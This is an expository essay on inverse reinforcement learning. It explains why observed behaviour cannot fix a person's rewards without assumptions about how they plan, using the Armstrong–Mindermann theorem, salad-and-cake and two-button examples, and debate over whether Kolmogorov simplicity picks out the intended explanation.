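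Economists and machine-learning researchers disagree about how much this assumes. Kang calls it a normalisation that leaves the model free to represent any preferences. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. The student's case supports Rawat and Rust. Setting the reward for resting to zero both when the paper is on track and when it is behind assumes that a student at rest doesn't mind which it is. Only the reward function in the last row of the table then fits the student's behaviour, so a student who dislikes writing and wants the paper done is wrongly described as someone who writes for pleasure.

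Some anchors are easier to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised-fiction readers in which Lee, Sudhir and Wang set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. A reader who has quit has no further episodes to look forward to, so this anchor leaves less room for error.

Some predictions don't depend on the anchor. If someone offered the student a bonus worth 0.1 for each evening of work, every row of the table would give the same prediction, work on 97% of evenings, because the bonus changes the rewards without changing what work leads to. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that this holds for whole classes of predictions. The effect of the co-author's arrival isn't in any of these classes, because the rows give different predictions for it.

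Machine-learning researchers have tried restricting rewards to depend only on the state, not on the action. For the student, this restriction picks out the middle row. Fu, Luo and Levine built it into a method called adversarial IRL, which learns a reward function and a potential separately. Rawat and Rust describe a test with a simulated four-legged ant. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, a policy from an older imitation method failed completely, but the reward function from adversarial IRL allowed the ant to learn a new way of crawling. The proof that the method finds the true reward function also requires actions to have certain, predictable outcomes. Even then, the method can't capture someone's dislike of the work itself, because working is an action and the reward function depends only on the state.

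### When beliefs are unknown as well

So far the observer has known what the person expects each action to lead to. Consider a third student, who dislikes work as much as the first one did but values a day on track at 1 instead of 0.5. This student believes that an evening's work has only a 50% chance of putting the paper on track. The expected benefit of working is $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.45$, the dislike of work subtracts 0.2, and the student works on 92% of evenings. This student behaves just like the first one because the more pessimistic belief offsets the stronger desire.

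The problem is much harder when the person's beliefs are unknown too. Even with two states and two actions, an observer must find four rewards, four believed probabilities and a discount factor, but the policy still supplies only two independent numbers. Rawat and Rust conclude that nobody can recover beliefs and rewards together without strong prior assumptions about them.

Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which a researcher can estimate from what happens. The researcher then has only the rewards left to infer. But the assumption rules out the planning fallacy, so the researcher could again mistake misjudgement for indifference. More data on how long papers take would make the estimated probabilities more accurate, but no closer to what the student believed.

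Researchers can also fix the rewards and infer the beliefs. Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong did this with professional tennis players, assuming that a server wants only to win the game. They attribute the players' suboptimal serve placement to distorted beliefs about the chance of winning. The assumption about rewards is reasonable in tennis because the rules define winning, but few decisions outside games have such a rule.

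### How well these models predict

Models of this sort can predict behaviour they were not fitted to if their assumptions are at least roughly right. Rawat and Rust cite two studies that fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and then accurately predicted how the treated group's behaviour would change. An early IRL model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes the researchers had held back.

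The Google Maps model, whose reward function has 360 million parameters, is the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of. Road travel suits the method unusually well, partly because the map shows where each road leads. The improvement in recommended routes is good evidence that the inferred rewards are useful for navigation, but weaker evidence that they are the drivers' real rewards, because every potential-shaped version of those rewards would recommend the same routes on the same roads. Rawat and Rust warn that an autonomous car whose reward function mixes human preferences with city traffic patterns may drive well in the city and fail in the countryside.

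People lose at chess to AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, so they evidently aren't perfect optimisers. Yet Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who aren't fully rational, or on distinguishing an inability to optimise from mistaken beliefs.

Amin and Singh's experiments assume perfect rationality, and the theorems of Magnac and Thesmar and of Cao and colleagues assume noisy rationality with a known discount factor and noise level. The co-author experiment also assumes noisy rationality. If the student still works on 92% of evenings after the co-author takes over, an observer who makes this assumption will conclude that the student enjoys writing. But a student who works out of habit, or who hasn't grasped that the paper is now safe, would do the same. Observing the student in more environments would help only if the observer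 already knew how habit and misunderstanding affect the way the student acts on their wants.

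## One policy, many pairs of planner and reward

If an observer does not know how a person plans, the person's behaviour places no limit on what the person might want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in one line in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of the Occam's razor paper they presented in 2018 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They add a third kind of ambiguity to the two that Amin and Singh described. It arises when the person may be irrational, and watching the person in more tasks won't necessarily remove it.

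### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an environment with finitely many states and actions but no rewards. Candidate reward functions again take values from −1 to 1. A planner can be any function from reward functions to policies, so it need not be sensible, and its output need not even depend on the reward function. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ and looks for a *compatible pair*, meaning a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ with $p(R) = \pi$. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that the person always takes the same action in the same state. They call this restriction very severe because it excludes most ways of learning from experience, but their results also hold without it.

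A person writes "salad" on a meal plan each morning and eats cake each evening. There are two states, morning and evening, with two actions in each. Both foods are in the fridge whichever one the person plans, so the morning's choice does not affect the evening's. A reward function consists of four numbers, one each for planning salad, planning cake, eating salad and eating cake. There are four possible policies, and the person follows "plan salad, eat cake".

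**Theorem 1.** For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

*Proof.* Let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$. ∎

Any four reward values are therefore compatible with the person choosing cake. Whether the person loves salad and hates cake or the reverse, some planner would produce that choice.

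Suppose the only rewards are −1, 0 and 1, so there are $3^4 = 81$ reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are $4^{81}$ possible planners. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners produce "plan salad, eat cake". If an observer initially treats all planners as equally likely, whatever the person's reward function, then this behaviour is equally probable under all 81 reward functions, and the observer learns nothing from it about which one is right.

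The observer would also learn almost nothing about the planner. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, a planner fits the behaviour if it produces that behaviour for at least one reward function. The behaviour therefore rules out only the planners that never output "plan salad, eat cake", which make up $(3/4)^{81}$ of all planners, or fewer than one in ten billion.

It is tempting to reply that a function that ignores its input does no planning, and that the theorem should not count it. But a ban on such functions changes very little. Pick any reward function $R$ and define

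$$p(R') = \begin{cases} \pi & \text{if } R' = R, \\ \text{the best policy for } R' & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This planner responds to its input and pursues every goal perfectly, except possibly the one the person has. If $R$ puts a high value on health, the planner describes someone who would pursue money, fame or cake flawlessly and fails only at eating well. A rule that people with similar goals must behave similarly would exclude this planner. The rule is plausible, but applying it requires comparing the person with people who want other things, and one person's policy doesn't show how those people would behave.

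### Six explanations of the same cake

Most people would think of three explanations for the salad and cake. The person may enjoy cake, and also enjoy the feeling of planning on salad. They may want to eat healthily but give in when the cake is in front of them. Or they may like cake, have no good reason to avoid it, and write "salad" every morning out of guilt. In the second explanation the mistake is eating the cake in the evening, and in the third it is writing "salad" in the morning.

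Armstrong and Mindermann build three further pairs mechanically from the policy. These are the *degenerate pairs*, and the same recipes work for any policy.

The first pair combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with the *indifferent planner* $p_\pi$ from the proof, which returns $\pi$ for every reward function. So $p_\pi(0) = \pi$, which describes a person who wants nothing but still follows $\pi$.

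The second uses the *greedy planner* $p_g$, which in each state picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner is a reward function for following the policy:

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The reward function $R_\pi$ gives 1 to the action the person takes in each state and 0 to every other action, so the greedy planner picks the person's action and $p_g(R_\pi) = \pi$. On this account, the person wants to do exactly what they do. The trivial reward function that Rawat and Rust warn about, the logarithm of each action's probability, is also built directly from the person's behaviour.

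The third comes from a move that works on any pair. For a planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function before using it, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. If $p(R) = \pi$, then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Negating a reward function with values between −1 and 1 keeps it in that range, so $-R$ is always an admissible reward function. Whenever $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, $(-p, -R)$ fits it too. Negating both parts of the greedy pair gives $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, which describes a person who dislikes everything they do and reliably picks the worst option.

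The table lists all six and gives the regret per day, ignoring discounting. Neither choice affects the other, so the regret is the sum of the morning's loss and the evening's.

| Explanation | Plan salad | Plan cake | Eat salad | Eat cake | Planner | Regret per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cake | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Picks the higher reward | 0 |
| Wants health but is tempted | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | Picks the higher reward after adding 1 for cake within reach | 0.8 |
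| Likes cake but feels guilty | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | Picks the higher reward after adding 1 for planning salad | 0.2 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and follows the policy | 0 |
| Wants to do exactly this | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Picks the higher reward | 0 |
| Tries to fail | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Picks the lower reward | 2 |

Every row predicts salad on the plan and cake on the plate, every day. In the second row, for instance, the planner compares 0.8 for eating salad with 0 + 1 for eating cake, and picks the cake. The loss is 0.8, because the extra 1 belongs to the planner and the person never receives it. In the last row the person gets −1 twice a day when they could have had 0 both times. (Armstrong and Mindermann give the regret of this kind of pair as −1 per step, but a shortfall from the best possible return can't be negative, and by their own definition it is +1.)

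A machine designed to help this person should act differently in each row. If the person likes cake, it should change nothing. If they are tempted, it should keep the plan and serve salad. If they feel guilty, it should write "cake" on the plan and serve cake. If they are trying to fail, it should write "cake" and serve salad, reversing both choices. These are the only four policies in this world, and each is best for someone who behaves exactly like this person.

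Reversing the signs also changes which choices count as mistakes. In the tempted person's case, it gives rewards of −0.2 for planning salad and −0.8 for eating salad, with 0 for the other two actions. Under these rewards the person dislikes salad, so eating cake in the evening is correct and planning salad in the morning is a mistake, with a regret of 0.2. When there are two options with different rewards and no later consequences, whatever is a mistake under $R$ is correct under $-R$. An observer who can't tell a reward function from its negative therefore can't tell whether any such choice was a mistake.

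### An agent with two buttons

The same problem arises for agents much simpler than a person. Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* demonstrates it with an agent, H, whose program would fit in a few lines of code. H has two buttons, 0 and 1, and starts by pressing button 0 on every turn. If an outsider presses a third button, X, H switches to button 1, and another press makes it switch back. After a large number of turns, H shuts off.

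Armstrong suggests three natural reward functions. $R_0$ counts presses of button 0, and $R_1$ counts presses of button 1. $R_2$ counts presses of button 0 when X has been pressed an even number of times, and presses of button 1 when X has been pressed an odd number of times. Suppose H runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the sixth turn. H then presses button 0 six times and button 1 four times in total. Its regret is 4 under $R_0$, 6 under $R_1$ and 0 under $R_2$.

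Armstrong interprets X differently under each reward function. Under $R_0$, he compares X to coercive brain surgery, which stops H from doing what it wants. Under $R_1$, X releases H from annoying social obligations that had held it back for six turns. Under $R_2$, X changes which button gives H pleasure, and H is rational throughout. The program contains only the rule for switching, without any of these interpretations. A reader of the essay asked why these three reward functions should be more natural than a constant reward, or one that counts presses of either button. Both of those also fit H's behaviour, with zero regret.

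Other readers objected that H is simpler than a thermostat and that the right answer is "none". One compared H to a retractable pen, which leaves marks on paper until someone presses the button at the end, and nobody thinks a pen wants anything. Armstrong replied that many human values that people haven't examined much behave like H, in that they are swayed by considerations that may or may not be relevant to them. For example, someone who stops wanting to move abroad after one conversation with their mother may have been persuaded by good reasons or given in to pressure.

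The objection is a good argument against assigning goals to H, but it doesn't help an observer who has already decided that people have goals. That observer still needs to know which changes in behaviour are changes of mind and which are interference. The same doubt can arise for a machine that clearly plans ahead. Armstrong's example is a chess program that goes out of its way to keep its bishops. It could be trying to keep them, or trying to win but using a badly programmed estimate of their value.

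### Why more environments don't help

When the observer knows that a person is noisily rational, watching them in a second environment can reveal what they want, as it did with the student and the co-author. A second environment seems able to do the same here. Suppose a flatmate starts shopping from the morning's plan, so that the person eats whatever they planned. A rational person who likes cake, with the rewards in the table's first row, would now get 0.8 a day from planning cake and only 0.2 from planning salad, so they would plan cake. Someone who wants health but is tempted would get 1 from planning salad and 0 from planning cake. If the person keeps writing "salad", they seem to have wanted salad all along.

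It does show this if the only candidates are a rational cake lover and a tempted health seeker. But the cake lover might not think ahead. A greedy planner compares 0.2 for planning salad with 0 for planning cake, and writes "salad" without considering what the flatmate will buy. The greedy and rational planners gave the same results in the original world, where the plan had no consequences, but they differ in the new one. The cake-loving reward function still fits the behaviour when paired with the greedy planner, which now has a regret of 0.6 a day.

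This repair works for any number of environments. Shah and colleagues write the planner as a function $D(w, r)$ of two inputs, a model $w$ of the world and a reward function $r$, so that the person can respond to new surroundings. If an observer has watched the person in worlds $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and recorded the policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, then the planner

$$D'(w_i, r) = \pi_i \quad \text{for every } r$$

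fits all the records with any reward function whatever. It looks up the world and returns what the person did there. A complete policy in Christiano's sense contains these records from the start, since the days on which the flatmate does the shopping are just more rows in the table.

Shah and colleagues therefore consider an extra assumption, that the person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They call it strong, because people probably have different rules of thumb for different tasks. Combined with a preference for simple planners, it counts against a planner that merely lists what the person did in each world, but it does not exclude the sign-reversed pair. Suppose the person is perfectly rational and has the reward function $r^*$. The return of any policy under $-r^*$ is minus its return under $r^*$, so in every environment the policy that does best by $r^*$ does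 worst by $-r^*$. An observer could conclude that the person plans in the same way everywhere, by minimising $-r^*$. A machine that then maximised $-r^*$ on the person's behalf would do the worst thing available. Shah and colleagues needed a further assumption to exclude this pair, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's goal in some of the tasks.

### What a trivial proof can establish

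Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial and the result unsurprising when planners are unrestricted. Two of the three anonymous reviewers of their conference paper found this part unimpressive. One wrote that the ambiguity of reward functions was already well known, and that existing methods still perform well enough in practice. Another argued that Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved the paper's "no free lunch" result in 2017, for a machine that sees only a corrupted version of its true reward. The corruption in that proof corresponds to the planner here, and with no assumptions about the corruption, no policy is safe from large losses. That reviewer thought the new contribution was the argument that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help. The third reviewer valued the set-up's generality, because the results apply to many kinds of IRL at once.

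The complaint about novelty is fair, but the theorem still rules out inferring what a person wants from their behaviour alone, however much data a program has and however good its algorithm is. The program must also rely on something else, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. They liken the result to Hume's point that an "ought" doesn't follow from an "is". The theorem gives a reason to look for the normative assumption in any method that seems to work without one.

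For example, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built a program that inferred both the preferences and the failings of simulated people choosing among vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle bars. It performed decently, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to the short list of planners it considered. The list had three types of planner, each with or without full knowledge of which restaurants were open. One was noisily rational, one gave in to a nearby doughnut shop without expecting to, and one foresaw the temptation. None of them aimed for the restaurants it liked least. Even so, the program sometimes concluded that either the choices were very noisy or the person didn't foresee temptation. Very noisy choices look much like the choices of someone who barely prefers one restaurant to another, so uncertainty about the noise makes the rewards uncertain too.

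Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) cite the result in *Supervised Reward Inference* and conclude from it that a method must either assume how people turn goals into behaviour or learn this from cases where the goals are already known. Their method learns it, so the known goals must come from a source other than the behaviour.

Theorem 1 covers only the case where every function counts as a planner, so it does not show that the necessary assumptions are hard to find. With a single known planner, as in the work on noisy rationality, little ambiguity remains. The restrictions that someone might actually propose, such as that people are fairly competent or have only the biases that psychologists have documented, fall between these extremes. Each has to be examined separately, because the theorem does not establish how much ambiguity it would leave.

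A long exchange under a later posting of the button essay concerned how much a few obvious restrictions would achieve. A commenter described going to the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He argued that this one observation is enough to discard the reward functions on which he wanted to be stabbed. Strictly speaking it isn't, because a person who wants to be stabbed and always does the opposite of what they want will also make a sandwich. The observation counts against that explanation only if we also assume that people don't behave like that. Hardly anyone would dispute this assumption, but it is about planners and doesn't come from the observation.

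Armstrong agreed that discarding any particular reward function is easy. Three rules are enough to remove every degenerate pair he had listed: humans have preferences, they are neither always rational nor always anti-rational, and their apparent preferences are genuine. But he doubted that a handful of such rules would lead to the right reward function, because a great many wrong ones would remain. The commenter thought a few more rules and a large set of examples might be good enough, and Armstrong asked to see the rules written down.

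The salad and cake example shows what each of them meant. If the person's life consisted only of the two daily choices, Armstrong's rules would remove four of the six rows, including the one in which the person simply likes cake. In the two remaining rows, the person either wants health but is tempted, or likes cake but feels guilty. Neither explanation is absurd, and people argue about cases like this. To choose between the explanations, a machine would need information about whether the person makes the mistake at the fridge in the evening or when planning meals in the morning.

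## Whether simplicity can pick out the right pair

Several explanations of the salad and cake look contrived. One describes a planner that pursues every goal flawlessly except the one the person has. Scientists usually dismiss such theories because a simpler one fits the facts. Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, is therefore an obvious candidate for the missing assumption. It seems to require no opinions about people, and it solves similar problems elsewhere in machine learning. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong writes that he initially thought it might help.

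### A measure of simplicity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object $x$, written $K_L(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program in the language $L$ that outputs $x$. A row of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a million times. For a record of a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record that outputs it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) traces the idea to independent work by Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin in the 1960s.

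Description lengths correspond to probabilities. In one of Bédard's examples, eight horses race repeatedly. The favourite wins half the time, and each of four outsiders wins one race in 64. The code with the shortest average length for reporting the winners uses one bit for the favourite and six bits for each of those outsiders. In general, a horse that wins with probability $2^{-n}$ gets a codeword of $n$ bits. A *simplicity prior* instead derives probabilities from lengths, giving an explanation of complexity $K$ a probability of roughly $2^{-K}$ before any data are considered. Each extra bit halves the probability, so an explanation that takes ten more bits than its rival starts out about a thousand times less likely.

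Such a prior normally avoids the conclusion of "no free lunch" theorems, which Theorem 1 resembles. Under those theorems, all learning algorithms do equally badly when averaged over all possible data. Suppose a sequence begins 0101010101. If every continuation is equally likely, the next digit is as likely to be 1 as 0. A simplicity prior favours 0, because a program that repeats "01" forever is shorter than one that repeats it five times and then does something else. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) rejects the assumption of equally likely data as absurd in any real situation, and *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) replaces it with a prior based on Kolmogorov complexity.

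Fewer than one in a million sequences of a given length can be shortened by more than 20 bits. But *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that data that can't be shortened like this are extremely uncommon in practice, and that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning from data that can. The prior doesn't need to be right at the start, because later data correct the early mistakes. For any sequence that a program can generate, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the sequence's complexity as an upper limit on the number of wrong predictions.

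In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong distinguishes this use of simplicity from a second one, which is to choose between theories that will never make different predictions. His example is a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Occam's razor favours plain general relativity, but the choice hardly matters, because a physicist who believed in the angels would predict everything just as well. Compatible planner-reward pairs also make identical predictions, but a machine that acts on one may do the opposite of a machine that acts on another. A simplicity prior would have to favour the right pair from the outset, because no later observation could correct it.

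### Degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible

Armstrong and Mindermann use six basic operations to prove that a short program for any compatible pair can be turned into a short program for each degenerate pair.

| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| $f_1(p) = (p, 0)$ | Attaches an empty reward function to a planner |
| $f_2(R) = (p_g, R)$ | Attaches the greedy planner to a reward function |
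| $f_3(p,R) = p(R)$ | Runs the planner to get the policy |
| $f_4(p,R) = (-p,-R)$ | Reverses both signs |
| $f_5(\pi) = p_\pi$ | Builds the planner that always returns this policy |
| $f_6(\pi) = R_\pi$ | Builds the reward function for following this policy |

In one pair, the person wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation. Running that pair's planner ($f_3$) produces the policy "plan salad, eat cake". Wrapping this policy in a planner that ignores its input ($f_5$) and attaching a reward of zero ($f_1$) gives the indifferent pair. This chain of three operations is $F_1$. A similar chain, $F_2$, produces the greedy pair, and $F_3$ produces the greedy pair's negative. $F_4$ is the sign reversal on its own.

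Each chain may make the shortest program longer. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if none of the four ever adds more than $c$ bits:

$$K_L\big(F_i(p,R)\big) - K_L(p,R) \le c \quad \text{for every pair } (p,R) \text{ and every } i.$$

**Proposition 7.** In a $c$-reasonable language, each of the three degenerate pairs is at most $c$ bits more complex than the simplest pair compatible with the person's policy.

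*Proof.* Let $(p,R)$ be the simplest compatible pair. Applying $F_1$ gives $(p_\pi, 0)$ and adds at most $c$ bits, so $K_L(p_\pi,0) \le K_L(p,R) + c$. The same argument with $F_2$ and $F_3$ covers the other two. ∎

**Proposition 8.** In a c-reasonable language, the complexities of $(p,R)$ and $(-p,-R)$ differ by at most $c$ bits.

*Proof.* Reversing the signs adds at most $c$ bits. Reversing them again restores the original pair, and this too adds at most $c$ bits, so neither pair can be more than $c$ bits longer than the other. ∎

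The value of $c$ depends on the language, not the person. A more complicated person has a longer program, but the extra length needed to turn it into a degenerate one doesn't grow.

### How much a reasonable language assumes

These proofs follow almost directly from the definition of a c-reasonable language. Proposition 8 is the definition applied to the sign reversal, and Proposition 7 adds one short step. The proofs don't show that $c$ is small. Armstrong and Mindermann leave this to intuition, but the intuition is hard to dispute. In Python, reversing the signs of an existing planner and reward function takes about 60 characters, or roughly 500 bits. The greedy planner is a loop that checks each action and stores the best so far. A program for everything a person would do in every situation would presumably be vastly longer than either piece of code.

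Armstrong and Mindermann describe an unreasonable language in which the symbol "0" stands for the intended pair and every other pair needs an enormously long program. Choosing the simplest pair gives the right answer in this language, but only because the language's designer built that answer in. Any two general-purpose languages agree about complexity up to a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

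Computer scientists have looked for a neutral language without success. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller tried to average over all universal computers, giving more weight to those that others can easily simulate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports that no stable set of weights exists. Requiring a short translation into some reference language would still leave somebody to choose that language.

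The choice of language matters little for prediction, because switching languages changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a bad choice can have drastic consequences for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a simplicity prior to decide how to act. The language matters just as much for choosing between compatible pairs, since the observer will never make a wrong prediction that could reveal a bad choice.

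An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS (2018) objected that the constant $c$ could be large and asked for an upper limit. The number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit, so if $c$ is large, a huge number of pairs could count as "among the simplest". The published paper doesn't give a limit. The Python estimate suggests hundreds of bits, which is small compared with a person's policy but corresponds to an enormous difference in probability.

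### Slow programs

A short program can take a long time to run. To choose an action, the greedy planner calculates the reward for every option. When the reward is for following the policy, each calculation requires working out what the person would do. With a thousand options, the planner runs the whole policy a thousand times to make one choice. A measure of simplicity that included running time might therefore exclude this pair.

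Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. Both add the length of a program for the planner to the length of a program for the reward function. One also adds the time needed to run the planner on the reward function, and the other adds the logarithm of that time. A pair's complexity is the lowest total over all programs that implement it. Neither measure excludes the indifferent pair, because its planner does not use the reward function and so runs about as fast as the policy. The logarithmic measure hardly affects the greedy pair, because running the policy a thousand times adds only about 10 bits.

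The measure that counts the full running time would rate the greedy pair as much more complex, unless the planner can read the reward function's source code. The planner could then check whether the code has the form "1 for whatever this policy does, otherwise 0" and, if so, run the policy once and return the result. According to *Proposition 10*, all three degenerate pairs then stay close to the minimum on both measures. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof, but the part about the indifferent pair is fairly clear and doesn't require the planner to read the source code.

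Limiting the complexity of only one component doesn't help. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function, and the greedy pair has about the simplest possible planner. Requiring the two components to be about equally complex would exclude both pairs, but it would allow a mixture of them. For example, the person could be indifferent in the mornings and, in the evenings, want to do exactly what they do.

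Machine-learning systems usually use regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training, instead of Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general. In his introduction to *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Shah takes the result as a sign that regularisation would fail too, but he cautions that the proof doesn't clearly extend to it.

### Is the intended pair more complex?

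Propositions 7 and 8 don't show that a simplicity prior would choose a degenerate pair. The intended pair is the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's goals and mistakes, and it might also be close to the minimum complexity, or even be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, *Conjecture 9*, that the intended pair is not close to the minimum. In the draft they sent to NeurIPS, they assumed that a person's biases are complex even for someone who already knows the policy. The reviewer who had asked about the constant called this assumption strong and unjustified, but found the explanation in their reply convincing. In the published paper, they support the conjecture with three informal arguments.

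The main argument is that describing human error takes a lot of information. In a 2004 study by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for various goods. This is anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a judgement. An accurate account of someone's mistakes would have to include how strong the effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it affects that person. The intended pair contains all this implicitly, because it determines the person's regret in every state. Recording the strength of anchoring for a thousand goods on a sixteen-point scale would take 4,000 bits, unless some rule generates the figures. The degenerate pairs have no such detail, because in each of them regret is the same at every step.

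But the policy already contains much of this information. Suppose someone would pay $20 for a box of chocolates after writing down a high number, $10 after a low number and $14 with no number at all. All three prices are in the policy. The intended pair adds only that the number is a distraction and that the chocolates are worth $14 to this person. One short rule, to ignore irrelevant numbers, might identify the value of each of the thousand goods. The policy would then supply the 4,000 bits, and the intended pair would need very few more.

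Saying what makes a number irrelevant is harder. A price tag also changes what people will pay, but it can be a sensible guide to quality, and nobody knows how many such exceptions a written rule would need. Armstrong similarly notes that the intended pair has to classify anchoring as a bias, but not the willingness to pay more for better-tasting chocolate. People make such distinctions easily, but Armstrong and Mindermann compare this ability to social skills, which also feel simple but are very hard to program.

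Their next argument is that an account of someone's mistakes involves many choices that the policy doesn't settle, since people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their own minds. A thousand independent yes-or-no choices would add 1,000 bits to any particular account. But if many accounts are acceptable, the simplest of them can consist of whichever choices take the fewest bits to describe. The argument works only if the shortest options are mostly unacceptable, or if the machine needs one particular person's answers.

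The last argument is that people have long looked for a simple method without finding one. Economists can derive preferences from choices only by assuming that the choices are rational, but someone who fails at an achievable goal may still have wanted to succeed. Philosophers have suggested adjusting principles and particular judgements until they agree, but this is too vague to program. These failures are only weak evidence that no simple method exists, because a short program can be extremely hard to find.

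### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his work on AI forecasting, replied that none of this rules out what he calls the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, which says that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the person's policy. He doesn't believe the hypothesis, but he thinks the case against it is weak.

The hypothesis is consistent with both propositions. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a billion bits long, and it stores the intended planner and reward function and applies the planner to the reward function. Any program for the indifferent pair has to produce the same policy, so the shortest one might contain this program plus 50 bits of wrapping. The indifferent pair would then be among the simplest, as Proposition 7 requires. But the intended pair would be 50 bits simpler, so the prior would make it $2^{50}$, or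 about a thousand trillion, times as probable.

Kokotajlo's central objection is that a pair can contain more information than the policy without being more complex. Every way of generating a policy includes details that the policy doesn't specify. He compares this to describing a long row of nines in words. The description is shorter than the number, even though it also contains information about spelling. So showing that the intended pair is complicated, or that it contains facts about bias, doesn't settle whether the shortest program for the policy already contains that pair.

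He also argues that, by the same reasoning, physicists could not discover the laws of nature. Let $C$ be the initial conditions of the universe, $L$ its laws and $E$ everything that happens, so that $L(C) = E$. This equation also has degenerate solutions. The initial conditions could be empty and the law could be that $E$ happens, or $E$ could be the initial conditions and the laws could do nothing. The true laws are also complicated and include information beyond the list of events, and physicists have not finished finding them. Yet most people think Occam's razor works in physics.

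Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict what happens. With unlimited data and perfect reasoning they would be finished, whereas someone with a complete human policy would still have to decide how to divide it. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, such as whether anyone would have launched a missile if somebody had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the only law is that $E$ happens, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so posting the codes would have been harmless. Another commenter suggested treating this as a prediction too, by giving the program a record that ends with the codes appearing online and asking what comes next.

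Shah agreed with Kokotajlo that simplicity and accuracy alone probably wouldn't find laws that could answer such questions. If they did, he wrote, it would be because the universe really runs on simple laws that don't depend on its starting state. He would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour in the same way.

Another commenter pointed out that laws act at every moment, so the universe's history shows the same laws acting on many different conditions. A planner acts on a reward function, but someone observing one person sees the planner act on only one reward function. This seems to be the most important difference between the two cases. Kokotajlo's comparison is a good objection to the inference that more information means more complexity, but it gives little reason to expect simplicity to work as well for people as it does for physics.

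### Two outputs against one

Armstrong's reply about information is that a program for the intended pair has to output more than a program for the policy. It outputs the policy and also the *bias function*, which measures how far the person's behaviour falls short in each state. He compares the two programs to zipped files. One unzips into a picture and perhaps a second picture that is blank, while the other unzips into the same picture and a second one full of detail. If the detailed picture is at least partly independent of the first, the file containing it must be larger.

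Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the point in dispute, because the second file needn't be noticeably larger if a short program can work out the detailed picture from the other one. Armstrong accepted that such a program might exist. But it would have to be simple, nobody has found one, and no elementary mathematical operation on a policy produces anything like a list of biases. He counted this as evidence against the hypothesis.

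He also gave a bound that makes the disagreement more precise. Let $A$ be the shortest program that generates the policy, and let $B$ be the shortest that generates both the policy and the bias function. Suppose $n$ programs no longer than $B$ generate the policy. In principle, someone who knew the policy could list them all and identify $B$ by its position, which takes $\log_2 n$ bits. If $B$ is 20 bits longer than $A$, then $n$ is at most about a million times some fixed constant, so 20 bits and a small fixed extra are enough. More generally, a standard result about Kolmogorov complexity gives

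$$K(\pi, b) \approx K(\pi) + K(b \mid \pi),$$

where $b$ is the bias function and $K(b \mid \pi)$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify it for someone who already has the shortest program for the policy. The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis can be true only if that number is close to zero. If it is 10,000, simplicity favours the indifferent pair by around $2^{10{,}000}$ to one.

Nobody has measured this number, so Kokotajlo is right that Conjecture 9 remains unproved. Still, Armstrong's view seems more likely. The hypothesis holds only if a very short calculation could identify a person's mistakes from a complete record of what they would do.

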